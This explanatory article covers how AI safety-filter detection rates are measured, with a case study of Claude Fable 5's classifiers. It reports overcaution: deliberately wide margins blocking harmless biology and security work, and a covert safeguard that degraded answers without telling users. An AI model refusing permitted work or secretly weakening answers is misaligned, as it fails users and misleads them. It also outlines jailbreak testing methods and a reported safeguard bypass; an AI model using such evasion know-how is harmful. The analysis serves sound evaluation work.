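# What percentage claims about catching harmful AI outputs measure

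## What a detection rate counts

A detection rate is the share of harmful cases that a safety system flags. Companies that build AI models, and vendors that sell protective software for them, publish these rates as evidence that their products are safe. They typically claim that a system catches 90, 95 or 99 percent of requests for help with a cyberattack, or of answers that would help someone develop a biological weapon. The figures matter to businesses choosing between products and to regulators reading safety documents.

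Two companies can both report 95 percent and mean different things by it, because each chooses what to count, which cases to test on and how sensitive to make the system. The arithmetic for comparing such claims is simple and long established. Doctors use it to judge screening tests for rare diseases. In both fields, a good test can still produce mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare.

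### What filters and monitors do

A *filter* is an automated system that blocks or reroutes a request or output it classes as harmful before the user gets the answer. A *monitor* flags conversations or actions for review and does not necessarily stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, distinguishes content filters, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, from monitors of user interactions, which look for signs of malicious use so that the developer can cut off the people responsible. When a filter or monitor detects something, the company can log the detection, remove or alter the content, flag the activity, shut the system down or trigger another failsafe.

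Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses small AI systems called classifiers as filters. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a classifier flags a biology question put to the model Claude Fable 5, the question goes instead to Opus 5, a capable model with less biological skill, which helps the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that family of models, describes both filters and monitors. Some classifiers can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it. Other automated systems search across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single exchange would reveal. For its later model Astra, OpenAI again combines system-level classifiers and offline detection with refusals trained into the model.

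Those trained refusals make any percentage harder to interpret. If a dangerous request produces no dangerous answer, the filter may have caught it, or the model may have declined. A test can cover the model alone, the filter alone, or everything together, and a rate for one of these is a poor guide to the others. OpenAI runs its benchmark tests of disallowed content without its system-level safeguards, so those tests cover the model alone.

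### The four outcomes

A case may be a request, an answer or a whole conversation. There are four possible outcomes, because each case is either harmful or harmless and the filter or monitor either flags it or passes it.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Caught (true positive) | Missed (false negative) |
| Harmless | False alarm (false positive) | Correctly passed (true negative) |

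Whether a case counts as harmful depends on its *reference label*, the judgment of a person or another model against which testers score the filter. Labels can be wrong, but the arithmetic takes them as given. Four fractions follow from the table:

- *Recall* is caught ÷ (caught + missed), the share of harmful cases that the filter flags. This is the detection rate, also known as the true-positive rate. Google's introductory course on machine learning gives "probability of detection" as yet another name.
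- The *false-positive rate* is false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correctly passed), the share of harmless cases that the filter flags by mistake.
- *Precision* is caught ÷ (caught + false alarms), the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful.
- The *base rate*, or prevalence, is (caught + missed) ÷ all cases, the share of everything that is harmful.

Recall and precision are easy to confuse because both start with the number of harmful cases that the filter caught. Recall divides that number by all the harmful cases, and precision divides it by all the cases the filter flagged. A claim on a sales page that a filter is right about harmful content 95 percent of the time could mean either. Neither is very useful alone, because a filter that flags everything has a recall of 100 percent, and a filter that flags only one blatantly harmful case a year has a precision of 100 percent.

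Precision also follows from the other three quantities:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The share of all cases that are harmful and flagged is base rate × recall. The share that are harmless but flagged is (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate. The sum of these is the share of all cases the filter flags, and precision is the fraction of flagged cases that are harmful.

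### One filter, a million conversations

Suppose people have 1,000,000 conversations with a model and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01 percent. The filter has a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 5,095 | about 994,905 | 1,000,000 |

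The filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful conversations. It also flags half a percent of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 5,000 false alarms. Precision is therefore 95 ÷ 5,095, or about 1.9 percent, which means that about 98 of every 100 flags are mistakes.

On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases, the same filter catches 950 of the harmful ones, misses 50 and raises 5 false alarms. Its precision is 950 ÷ 955, or 99.5 percent.

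Both figures are correct. The test set has one harmless case for every harmful one, so a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent produces few false positives, whereas the million conversations include 9,999 harmless ones for every harmful one. Even if the filter caught all 100 harmful conversations, precision would rise only to about 2 percent. To make half the flags correct at a recall of 95 percent, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.0095 percent, or roughly one harmless conversation in 10,500, which is about fifty times lower than before.

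How much a precision of 1.9 percent matters depends on what happens to flagged conversations. If the system is a filter that sends flagged requests to a weaker model, about one harmless conversation in 200 gets a worse answer, which a company may accept. If it is a monitor that sends flagged conversations to human reviewers, they read about 54 for every harmful one they find. The reviewers never see the 5 harmful conversations the monitor missed. On live traffic (real users' requests and the outputs they receive), the company also doesn't know that there were 100 harmful conversations in total, which it would need to know to calculate recall.

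A base rate of one in ten thousand is plausible. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model write new replies in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations and graded them automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy and about 70 would contain disallowed sexual content. These rates describe the model's replies, so they don't directly measure the share of users who ask for something harmful. They are also rates per turn, and the rate for ten-turn conversations could be up to ten times higher.

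### Moving the threshold

Most filters score each case before giving a verdict. The *threshold* is the score above which the filter flags the case, and whoever runs the filter can change it. Raising the threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. Recall then stays constant or falls, according to a Google quiz for students. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate.

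The table below keeps the million conversations and adds two invented settings for the same filter.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.05% | 20 | about 500 | 13.8% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.5% | 5 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Low | 99% | 3% | 1 | about 30,000 | 0.3% |

Moving from the high setting to the middle one catches 15 more harmful conversations and adds about 300 false alarms for each. Moving from the middle setting to the low one catches 4 more and adds over 6,000 false alarms for each. The exact numbers depend on the filter, but the last few points of recall usually add the most false alarms per catch, because the harmful conversations still missed are the ones that look most like harmless ones. All three rows describe the same filter, so its maker could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 80,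 95 or 99 percent.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a choice. The company deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to flag some requests that are probably benign, and calls these a safety margin. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It expected to block many more harmless requests and miss fewer harmful ones, and it accepted that the false alarms would frustrate users.

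Developers usually need a rule for setting the threshold. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several of Anthropic's filters so that each would refuse 0.1 percent of the chats in WildChat, a public dataset of conversations between people and a chatbot. This fixes how often ordinary users are refused, and recall depends on the resulting threshold. For a classifier that uses little compute and only passes suspicious exchanges on to a more accurate one, they chose a threshold that would flag the vast majority of examples from the company's own red-teaming, in which testers attack the system on purpose. A false alarm matters little at that stage because it leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

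Moving a threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, a developer has to improve the classifier's scores. A change in the published figures can come from either source. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier. To tell whether a filter with fewer false alarms is better or just more permissive, a reader also needs its recall before and after the change.

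Sometimes outside testers cannot change a filter's threshold. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 filters and found that several commercial ones, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, return a verdict without a score. Testers can measure these filters only at the setting they receive.

### Summary scores and the base rate

Each threshold gives a different pair of recall and false-positive rate, so researchers often summarize them all in one number, usually the area under the *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic"). The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect filter has an area of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

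The area does not depend on the base rate, because recall is calculated only from harmful cases and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, 2019) illustrates this by deleting a random half of the harmful (positive) cases. Recall and the false-positive rate do not change, but precision drops. With 50 harmful conversations in the million instead of 100, the filter in the example would still have a recall of 95 percent, but its precision would be about 0.9 percent. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a case where the area is 0.934 whether positives make up 50 or 5 percent of the data, while precision falls from 94.4 to 47.2 percent.

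A poor filter can also have an area close to 1, because the area averages over thresholds that nobody would use. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) raises this objection about detectors of faked video and voice. If a filter scores 1 percent of harmless conversations above every harmful one and the rest below, its area is 0.99, but it catches no harmful conversations at a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent.

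*F1* is another common summary, calculated at a single threshold. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it stays close to the lower of the two when they are far apart. F1 depends on the base rate because precision does, so the filter in the example has an F1 of 0.97 on the balanced test set and 0.04 on the million conversations.

F1 can also rank products differently from recall. On messaging platforms in Kang and colleagues' tests, the filter WildGuard caught 85.1 percent of the harmful cases and LLM Guard caught 78.1 percent, yet LLM Guard scored slightly higher on F1, 76.8 to 76.0 (on a scale of 100). Each vendor could advertise the measure on which its product scored higher. Kang and colleagues balanced their test set with harmless counterparts for the harmful examples, so their F1 scores apply to settings where harmful and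 harmless cases are about equally common.

A reader can sometimes adjust a score for a different mix of harmful and harmless outputs. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows how precision at a fixed recall changes with the ratio of positive to negative cases. Someone who knows a filter's recall and false-positive rate can calculate its expected precision at any base rate. If the reader has only a precision or F1 score, they also need to know the test set's mix to adjust the score for another setting.

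*Accuracy* is the share of all cases, harmful and harmless together, that the filter gets right: (caught + correctly passed) ÷ all cases. When harm is rare, accuracy barely measures how well a filter catches it. A filter that never flags anything is right about all 999,900 harmless conversations and wrong about the 100 harmful ones, so its accuracy is 99.99 percent. The filter that catches 95 of those 100 scores lower, at 99.50 percent, because it raises 5,000 false alarms and accuracy counts each one the same as a miss. On the balanced test set, the working filter scores 97.25 percent and the idle one 50 percent. A vendor who writes "99 percent accurate" may mean recall or something else, but read literally, the phrase could describe a filter that catches no harm.

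### Shares of what?

None of these fractions defines what counts as one case. The *denominator* of a percentage is the set of cases it is a share of, and published figures about harmful AI outputs use at least six different ones. The claims below are invented. All but the last two, which are about ordinary use, describe the same test. In it, 20 testers with one account each make 1,000 attempts to get harmful answers over 100 sessions, trying each of 50 forbidden questions 20 times. Thirty attempts succeed.

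| Denominator | An invented claim |
|---|---|
| Attempts | "The filter stopped 970 of 1,000 attempts" (97%). |
| Questions | "For 40 of 50 forbidden questions, no attempt ever got a harmful answer" (80%). |
| Sessions | "Testers got nothing harmful in 75 of 100 sessions" (75%). |
| Accounts | "Of 20 accounts, 12 never received a harmful answer" (60%). |
| Flagged items | "Reviewers read 500 flagged conversations and found 10 harmful" (2%). |
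| All traffic | "The filter blocked 0.5% of all requests last month." |

The rates of 97, 80, 75 and 60 percent all describe the same afternoon's testing. A question, session or account counts as a failure if any of its many attempts succeeds, so its rate is lower than the rate per attempt. How much lower depends on whether the successes cluster. The rate per question would have been 96 percent if the thirty successes had fallen on only two of the questions, and 40 percent if each had fallen on a different question. Researchers often report the *attack success rate* instead, which is the share of deliberate attempts that get a harmful answer. Here it is 3 percent per attempt.

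The share of flagged items that prove harmful is precision. The share of all traffic that a filter flags is a different measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that the final version of their system flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic. When harm is very rare, this share nearly equals the false-positive rate, because nearly everything the filter flags is harmless. In the million-conversation example, the share flagged is 0.51 percent and the false-positive rate is 0.5 percent. The share flagged measures the burden on users quite well, but not how much harm the filter catches, since a filter that let every harmful request through could flag the same share.

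A detection rate may also count only the traffic that a filter or monitor examines. *Coverage* is the proportion of all traffic that it examines, and a company may leave out some products, some languages or customers with special agreements. If a monitor examines half of all conversations and catches 95 percent of the harmful ones in that half, it catches 47.5 percent of harmful conversations overall, assuming harm is equally common in the other half.

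## Five percentages reported for one model's filters

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published four percentages about the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and an anonymous outsider measured a fifth. The figures range from 0.03 percent to over 99 percent, but all five may be correct because each measures something different.

### Launch, suspension and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's launch post, Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to an older, less capable model, then Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. According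 to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal instead, unless they turn fallback on.

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. On August 7, Anthropic announced a narrower biology filter.

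| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Safeguards in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions with a fallback | All sessions in "early data" | Launch version |
| About 0.03% | Traffic affected by a separate safeguard on AI development | All traffic | Launch version (an advance estimate) |
| Over 99% | Blocked uses of the technique Amazon reported | All uses of it that Anthropic tested | July version |
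| About 85% | Reduction in biology fallbacks | Biology fallbacks before the update | August version |
| 36% | Blocked exam questions | 120 harmless exam questions | Undated |

### Fallbacks in under 5 percent of sessions

The launch post gives this figure as an average. Anthropic published it on the day of release, so the "early data" behind it presumably came from testing and early customers. The figure also predates the two changes to the filters, one making them stricter and the other looser.

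Like any share of traffic flagged, the figure reflects the burden on users, not how much harm the filters catch. It measures that burden only roughly, because a session with one diverted request counts the same as a session with fifty.

An average over all sessions also hides how much the fallback rate varies between users. Someone who uses the model only for accounting might never see a fallback, but The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling whose account hit one on the first turn of essentially every session.

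Fallback rates also varied by subject in tests on fixed sets of tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company that had access before launch, recorded fallbacks in about 8 percent of tasks across its main index, mostly on science questions. On a benchmark of practical work tasks, it recorded 2 percent. Anthropic's figure lies between the two, and neither result contradicts it.

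In September, Artificial Analysis tested the next version, Fable 5.1, and reported that fallback models had produced about 4 percent of the output tokens (the word fragments that models write). Comparing this with the earlier 8 percent doesn't show whether fallbacks became rarer, because the earlier figure was a share of tasks, which counts long and short answers equally, while a share of tokens gives long answers more weight.

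### An estimate of 0.03 percent of traffic

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, aimed at people using it to build their own advanced AI models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. The safeguard weakened the model's answers without telling the user, rather than causing a fallback, so a session in which it acted could still count as free of fallbacks in the under-5-percent figure.

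"Traffic" is undefined in the estimate and could mean requests, conversations or tokens, so the figure is hard to compare with a rate per session. If every session had 100 requests and 5 percent of sessions had exactly one fallback, 0.05 percent of requests would fall back. The choice of unit could therefore explain most of the apparent gap between 5 percent and 0.03 percent.

The safeguard could also affect a large share of the traffic from some organizations, even though it affects a small share overall. Suppose all the affected traffic came from 0.1 percent of organizations. If each sent an average amount, the safeguard would affect 30 percent of their traffic. If they were heavy users who together sent 1 percent of all traffic, it would affect 3 percent of their traffic.

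Nobody outside the company could have checked the estimate, because the affected answers showed no sign of the intervention. AI researchers objected strongly to the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company apologized the day after launch and said it would make the safeguard visible. The company also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. The revised system card describes an ordinary fallback for these requests and no longer includes the estimate in that passage.

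### Over 99 percent of cases, for one technique

This is the only one of the five figures that bears on recall. Anthropic trained the new cybersecurity classifier to target the behavior in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company did not publish the number of cases or how it produced them. It said the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, though not enough detail to help an attacker.

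A result above 99 percent with at least one miss requires more than 100 cases. One miss in 150 cases would give such a result, but a test of that size leaves considerable uncertainty, because a filter that really missed 3 percent of cases would do that well or better in about 6 of every 100 such tests.

Even a very large test would cover only this technique, which Anthropic already knew when it trained the classifier. A filter that blocks a known technique every time can still miss a new one. The improvement also had a drawback, since Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't give a number.

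Whether the blocked cases were harmful is also debatable. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and that many less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. By that account, the 99 percent is largely the rate at which low-risk requests were blocked. The government, which imposed export controls after learning of the report, seems to have considered the risk more serious. Anthropic and the government might have labelled these cases differently, which would change the recall.

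The system card also reports recall on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which an AI tries to build working attacks from 41 known vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. In Anthropic's test, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3 percent. They took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, and the count treats late flags the same as early ones. The attempts were also standard benchmark tasks, so the result does not show how the filters handle someone trying to avoid detection.

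### The safety margin

Anthropic places the behavior in Amazon's report inside the safety margin, among the probably harmless requests that its filters block on purpose. A later post by Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- *Prohibited use* includes writing ransomware.
- *High-risk dual use* includes penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission.
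- *Low-risk dual use* includes scanning publicly accessible systems.
- *Benign use* includes debugging and installing security updates.

Anthropic wants Fable 5's filters to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories. It expects many low-risk requests to get through, but the filters block a large fraction of these, as well as some benign requests. In practice, a request has to look clearly safe to pass.

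Anthropic chose the wide margin partly to release Fable 5 sooner. In its August post, the company says that waiting for more precise biology filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocking almost all biology let people use the model for everything else in the meantime.

Anthropic also considers a missed harmful request far worse than a false alarm. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, whereas most people who trigger a false alarm in its apps still get an answer from another model. If a miss does *k* times as much damage as a false alarm, blocking a request reduces the expected damage whenever its chance of being harmful exceeds 1 ÷ (*k* + 1). If 10,000 is the right estimate of *k*, the filter should block even a request with a 1-in-5,000 chance of being harmful, although nearly all requests blocked at that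 level would be harmless.

Harmful biology is also hard to recognize. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and a person with bad intentions can describe dangerous work as ordinary research. Finally, the margin is a buffer against jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the filter may only get answers to requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic interprets the Amazon case this way.

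These are good reasons for having a margin, but how wide it should be depends on how many more harmful requests the filters catch at the wider setting. Anthropic has not published recall at two settings for comparison.

The margin also affects which blocks count as "false positives". When Fable 5 blocks an authorized penetration tester, it blocks a harmless person, but the filter is working as designed. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block, so the tester's request would not count. It would count in a false-positive rate based on whether the request was harmful.

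### About 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks

The August figure is a relative reduction, so the number of fallbacks it removes depends on the earlier rate. An 85 percent reduction would lower a biology fallback rate of 2 percent of sessions to 0.3 percent, and a rate of 0.2 percent to 0.03 percent. Anthropic had deliberately made the earlier filter very broad. The figure comes from the company's own testing and covers only biology, so a reader cannot apply it to the under-5-percent figure for all fallbacks.

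In the post, Anthropic says it verified that the retrained classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no miss rate. Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks, 990 on harmless requests and 10 on harmful ones, and the new filter causes 150. That is an 85 percent reduction whether the new filter lets through 850 harmless requests and still catches all 10 harmful ones, or lets through 840 harmless requests and all 10 harmful ones.

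The average also combines users who could experience the update very differently, such as students and drug developers. Anthropic expected the largest improvement on everyday health and educational questions, but it kept blocking professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. LatchBio, a biology software company, later tested Fable 5.1 on its own benchmarks, and the model refused all the long-horizon tasks and nearly all the therapeutics tasks.

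When Anthropic released new models in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeated the 85 percent figure for the biology filter and reported that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Because the cybersecurity figure is a per-session rate for only some users, comparing the two figures does not show that the biology filter improved more.

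### 43 of 120 harmless questions

The fifth figure comes from *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated web page by an unnamed author. The author used Anthropic's coding tool to ask Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The safeguards blocked 43 of the 120, or 36 percent. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

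| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |

The 36 percent depends on the author's choice of subjects. The block rate was 71 percent (32 of 45) in biology, chemistry and medicine, and zero in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. A class that asked nine mathematics questions for every biology question would see about 10 percent blocked. The author also included virology and computer security, where blocks were to be expected, but removing them still leaves about 36 percent (32 of 90).

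Fifteen questions per subject is also very few. A filter that blocked 18 percent of philosophy questions would still let 15 in a row through about one time in twenty. The author also measured the filters at only one point in time. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared.

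The computer security questions behind the zero asked for textbook knowledge, whereas the ExploitBench tasks asked the model to build attacks, so the zero does not mean that the cybersecurity filters were inactive. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a round-up of independent tests, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Outside testers' rates for "cybersecurity questions" therefore range from zero to nearly 100 percent.

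Anthropic's own rate for harmless prompts is far below 36 percent. According to the system card, Fable 5 refused 0.01 percent of them without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and 0.49 percent in the Claude app. Those prompts touch on sensitive subjects across 16 areas of the company's usage policy, so they differ from a set weighted toward biology and chemistry. Also, a question that fell back to Opus 4.8 and was answered there presumably would not count as a refusal.

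Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) provide stronger outside evidence in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. After Fable 5 returned in July, they gave it 6,845 questions from eight biomedical benchmarks and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. The model refused to answer 1,945 of the questions.

| Benchmark | Subject | Refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
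| RareBench | Rare-disease diagnosis | 1,115 of 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 71 of 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Biomedical literature | 200 of 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | Medical licensing exams | 222 of 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exams | 305 of 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist exams | 32 of 400 | 8.0% |

Okonkwo and colleagues also tested two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 for comparison, and none of the three refused more than 0.4 percent of the questions on any text benchmark. On MedQA, 92 percent of Fable 5's refusals were on questions from the exam's basic-science stage, which is consistent with the probe, in which the filter blocked every high-school biology question. The researchers asked each question only once, so they could not measure how much the rates vary between runs.

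The overall refusal rate also depends on the choice of questions. It is 28 percent with RareBench included and 14.5 percent without it. Neither figure is an estimate of how often doctors or patients would get a refusal, because nobody chose the benchmarks to match what they ask.

Okonkwo and colleagues note that their rates are well above Anthropic's figure of under 5 percent of sessions, and suggest that the filter may be acting outside its stated scope. Anthropic's posts suggest a simpler explanation. The company said in its launch post that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back, and in its August post that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology. If 3 percent of sessions involved biology and all of them hit a fallback, and another 1 percent hit one for other reasons, the overall rate would be about 4 percent. That would match Anthropic's figure even though a biologist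 would find the model almost unusable for work.

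## The case for a shared test set

The five percentages for Fable 5 are hard to compare because each came from a different set of cases. People who build filters and benchmarks can solve this by labeling each case in a single, fixed set as harmful or harmless and running every product on that set. No filter can then outscore another by getting easier cases. Other researchers can repeat the measurement, and a developer can rerun the set on each new version to see whether it has improved.

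The labels matter as much as the fixed cases. Nobody can calculate recall on live traffic, because the number of harmful cases is unknown. A test set may be artificial, but a tester who writes 1,000 harmful prompts knows the total and can count the misses as well as the catches.

In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argued for standardized tests, released a collection of five safety benchmarks and ran 24 models on it. They cited a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Developers that published safety results generally chose a narrow set of tests, which varied by company. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, itself runs the same tests on every model on its public dashboard. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* says this allows "apples-to-apples comparisons".

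A current example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. It reports how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. The rate is 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both rates come from the same test, so a reader can conclude that Neon's safeguards failed about four times as often on it. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from rerunning the test.

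### Ten thousand synthetic jailbreaks

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers system, from early 2025, shows how much a developer can learn from a fixed test. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what content to allow or block. A model generates examples from these rules, and Anthropic uses the examples to train two classifiers. One screens the user's prompt, and the other the answer as the model writes it.

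Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built the test in *Constitutional Classifiers* from ten questions about chemical weapons. They disguised each question in many ways, combining published jailbreaks with ciphers, translations and tricks from their own testing. They kept only the prompts that got a harmful answer from a version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse. They also set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data.

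Another model graded the answers against a checklist of technical details. An attempt counted as successful if the answer addressed the original question, covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, and included at least two distinct harmful topics.

According to Anthropic's announcement of the system, 86 percent of 10,000 synthetic prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the classifiers, compared with 4.4 percent with them.

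The same test also let the researchers compare their trained classifiers with three alternatives in which a general-purpose model followed written instructions to act as the classifier. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any of the alternatives and added the fewest refusals. Training on examples of harmless content improved their robustness by over 40 percent, probably because it helped them tell ordinary chemistry from weapons chemistry. No single disguise the researchers tested worked on all ten questions. Comparing the designs on live traffic would have exposed the public to each weaker version.

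A shared test set also needs fixed harmless cases. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. In ordinary users' chemistry conversations, they blocked 3.4 percent on top of the model's own refusals. Their false-positive rate was 1.5 percent on chemistry questions from MMLU and 26 percent on those from GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

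Comparisons over time also need the same harmless cases. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries, 87 percent less than the original. That matches a fall from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent, but the 0.38 is a rise in refusals across 5,000 sampled conversations, while the 0.05 comes from a month of traffic to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Running both systems on the same conversations would show how much of the fall came from better classifiers.

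### Two meanings of "95 percent"

Anthropic has described the 2025 result as a percentage of two different totals. The original announcement says that the guarded model refused over 95 percent of all jailbreak attempts. The later post says that the classifiers blocked 95 percent of the attacks that might otherwise have got past Claude's own safety training.

Out of 10,000 attempts, 8,600 would succeed against the unguarded model and 440 against the guarded one. The guarded model therefore refuses 9,560 of 10,000, or 95.6 percent. The classifiers stop 8,160 of the 8,600 that would have succeeded, or 94.9 percent. (This assumes that the 440 are all among the 8,600, which may not be exactly true, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.)

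If *u* is the success rate without the filter and *g* is the rate with it, the two measures are:

- share of all attempts refused = 1 − *g*
- share of would-be successes stopped = 1 − *g* ÷ *u*

They nearly agree in Anthropic's test because *u* was 86 percent. They differ much more when the model already refuses most attempts by itself. The two middle rows of this table are invented.

| Test | Success without filter | Success with filter | All attempts refused | Would-be successes stopped |
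|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's synthetic prompts | 86% | 4.4% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| Stronger model, weak filter | 10% | 4.4% | 95.6% | 56% |
| Stronger model, strong filter | 10% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 95% |
| Anthropic's red-team prompts, input classifier only | 14% | 2% | 98% | 86% |

If the unprotected model had let through only 10 percent of attacks and the guarded model still let through 4.4 percent, the two measures would be about 40 points apart. Both hypothetical filters could be advertised as "95 percent effective", although one lets through almost nine times as many attacks as the other. Without a filter, the stronger model would still refuse 90 percent of attempts.

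The last row comes from a sample of prompts that people wrote while attacking an earlier prototype. Most of those prompts failed even without classifiers, so the input classifier looks better when measured by the share of all attempts refused than by the share of would-be successes stopped. When Sharma and colleagues used both classifiers, the success rate fell to 0.5 percent, which gives 99.5 percent by the first measure and about 96 percent by the second.

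Someone judging the risk from a finished product needs the first measure, because it doesn't matter to the public whether the model or the filter refused. A company deciding whether to buy a filter for its own model needs the second. Publishing *u* and *g* lets readers calculate both.

A test also needs a rule for answers that the filter stops partway. In a separate check by Sharma and colleagues on 10,000 complete answers, the filter blocked 96.7 percent. But users see the text as the model writes it, until the filter stops it. When the researchers cut the blocked answers off at that point, 117 already contained harmful information. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to about 95.5 percent.

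### Comparing filters at different thresholds

Benchmarks for filters usually report several measures. Kang and colleagues built POLY-GUARD from more than 150 published safety policies in areas such as social media, finance and cybersecurity. A model wrote examples that each broke a specific rule, then rewrote them as harmless examples on the same topic. For each filter, the benchmark reports recall, the false-positive rate and F1.

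Recall alone cannot rank two filters whose thresholds differ, because a filter can gain recall simply by flagging more of everything. On a test set that is half harmful, a reader can work out the false-positive rate from the other two scores:

false-positive rate = 2 × recall ÷ F1 − recall − 1

The table applies this to four filters' results on messaging platforms. The last column is approximate because it assumes an exactly even split and an F1 score calculated from all the cases together.

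| Filter | Recall | F1 | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 85.1% | 76.0 | 39% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 81.6% | 71.1 | 48% |
| LLM Guard | 78.1% | 76.8 | 25% |
| MDJudge 2 | 72.4% | 73.7 | 24% |

Some of these comparisons are easy. WildGuard catches more harmful messages than Granite Guardian and flags fewer harmless ones. LLM Guard catches about 6 percentage points more of the harmful messages than MDJudge 2 does, at almost the same false-positive rate, so it is the better filter on this test.

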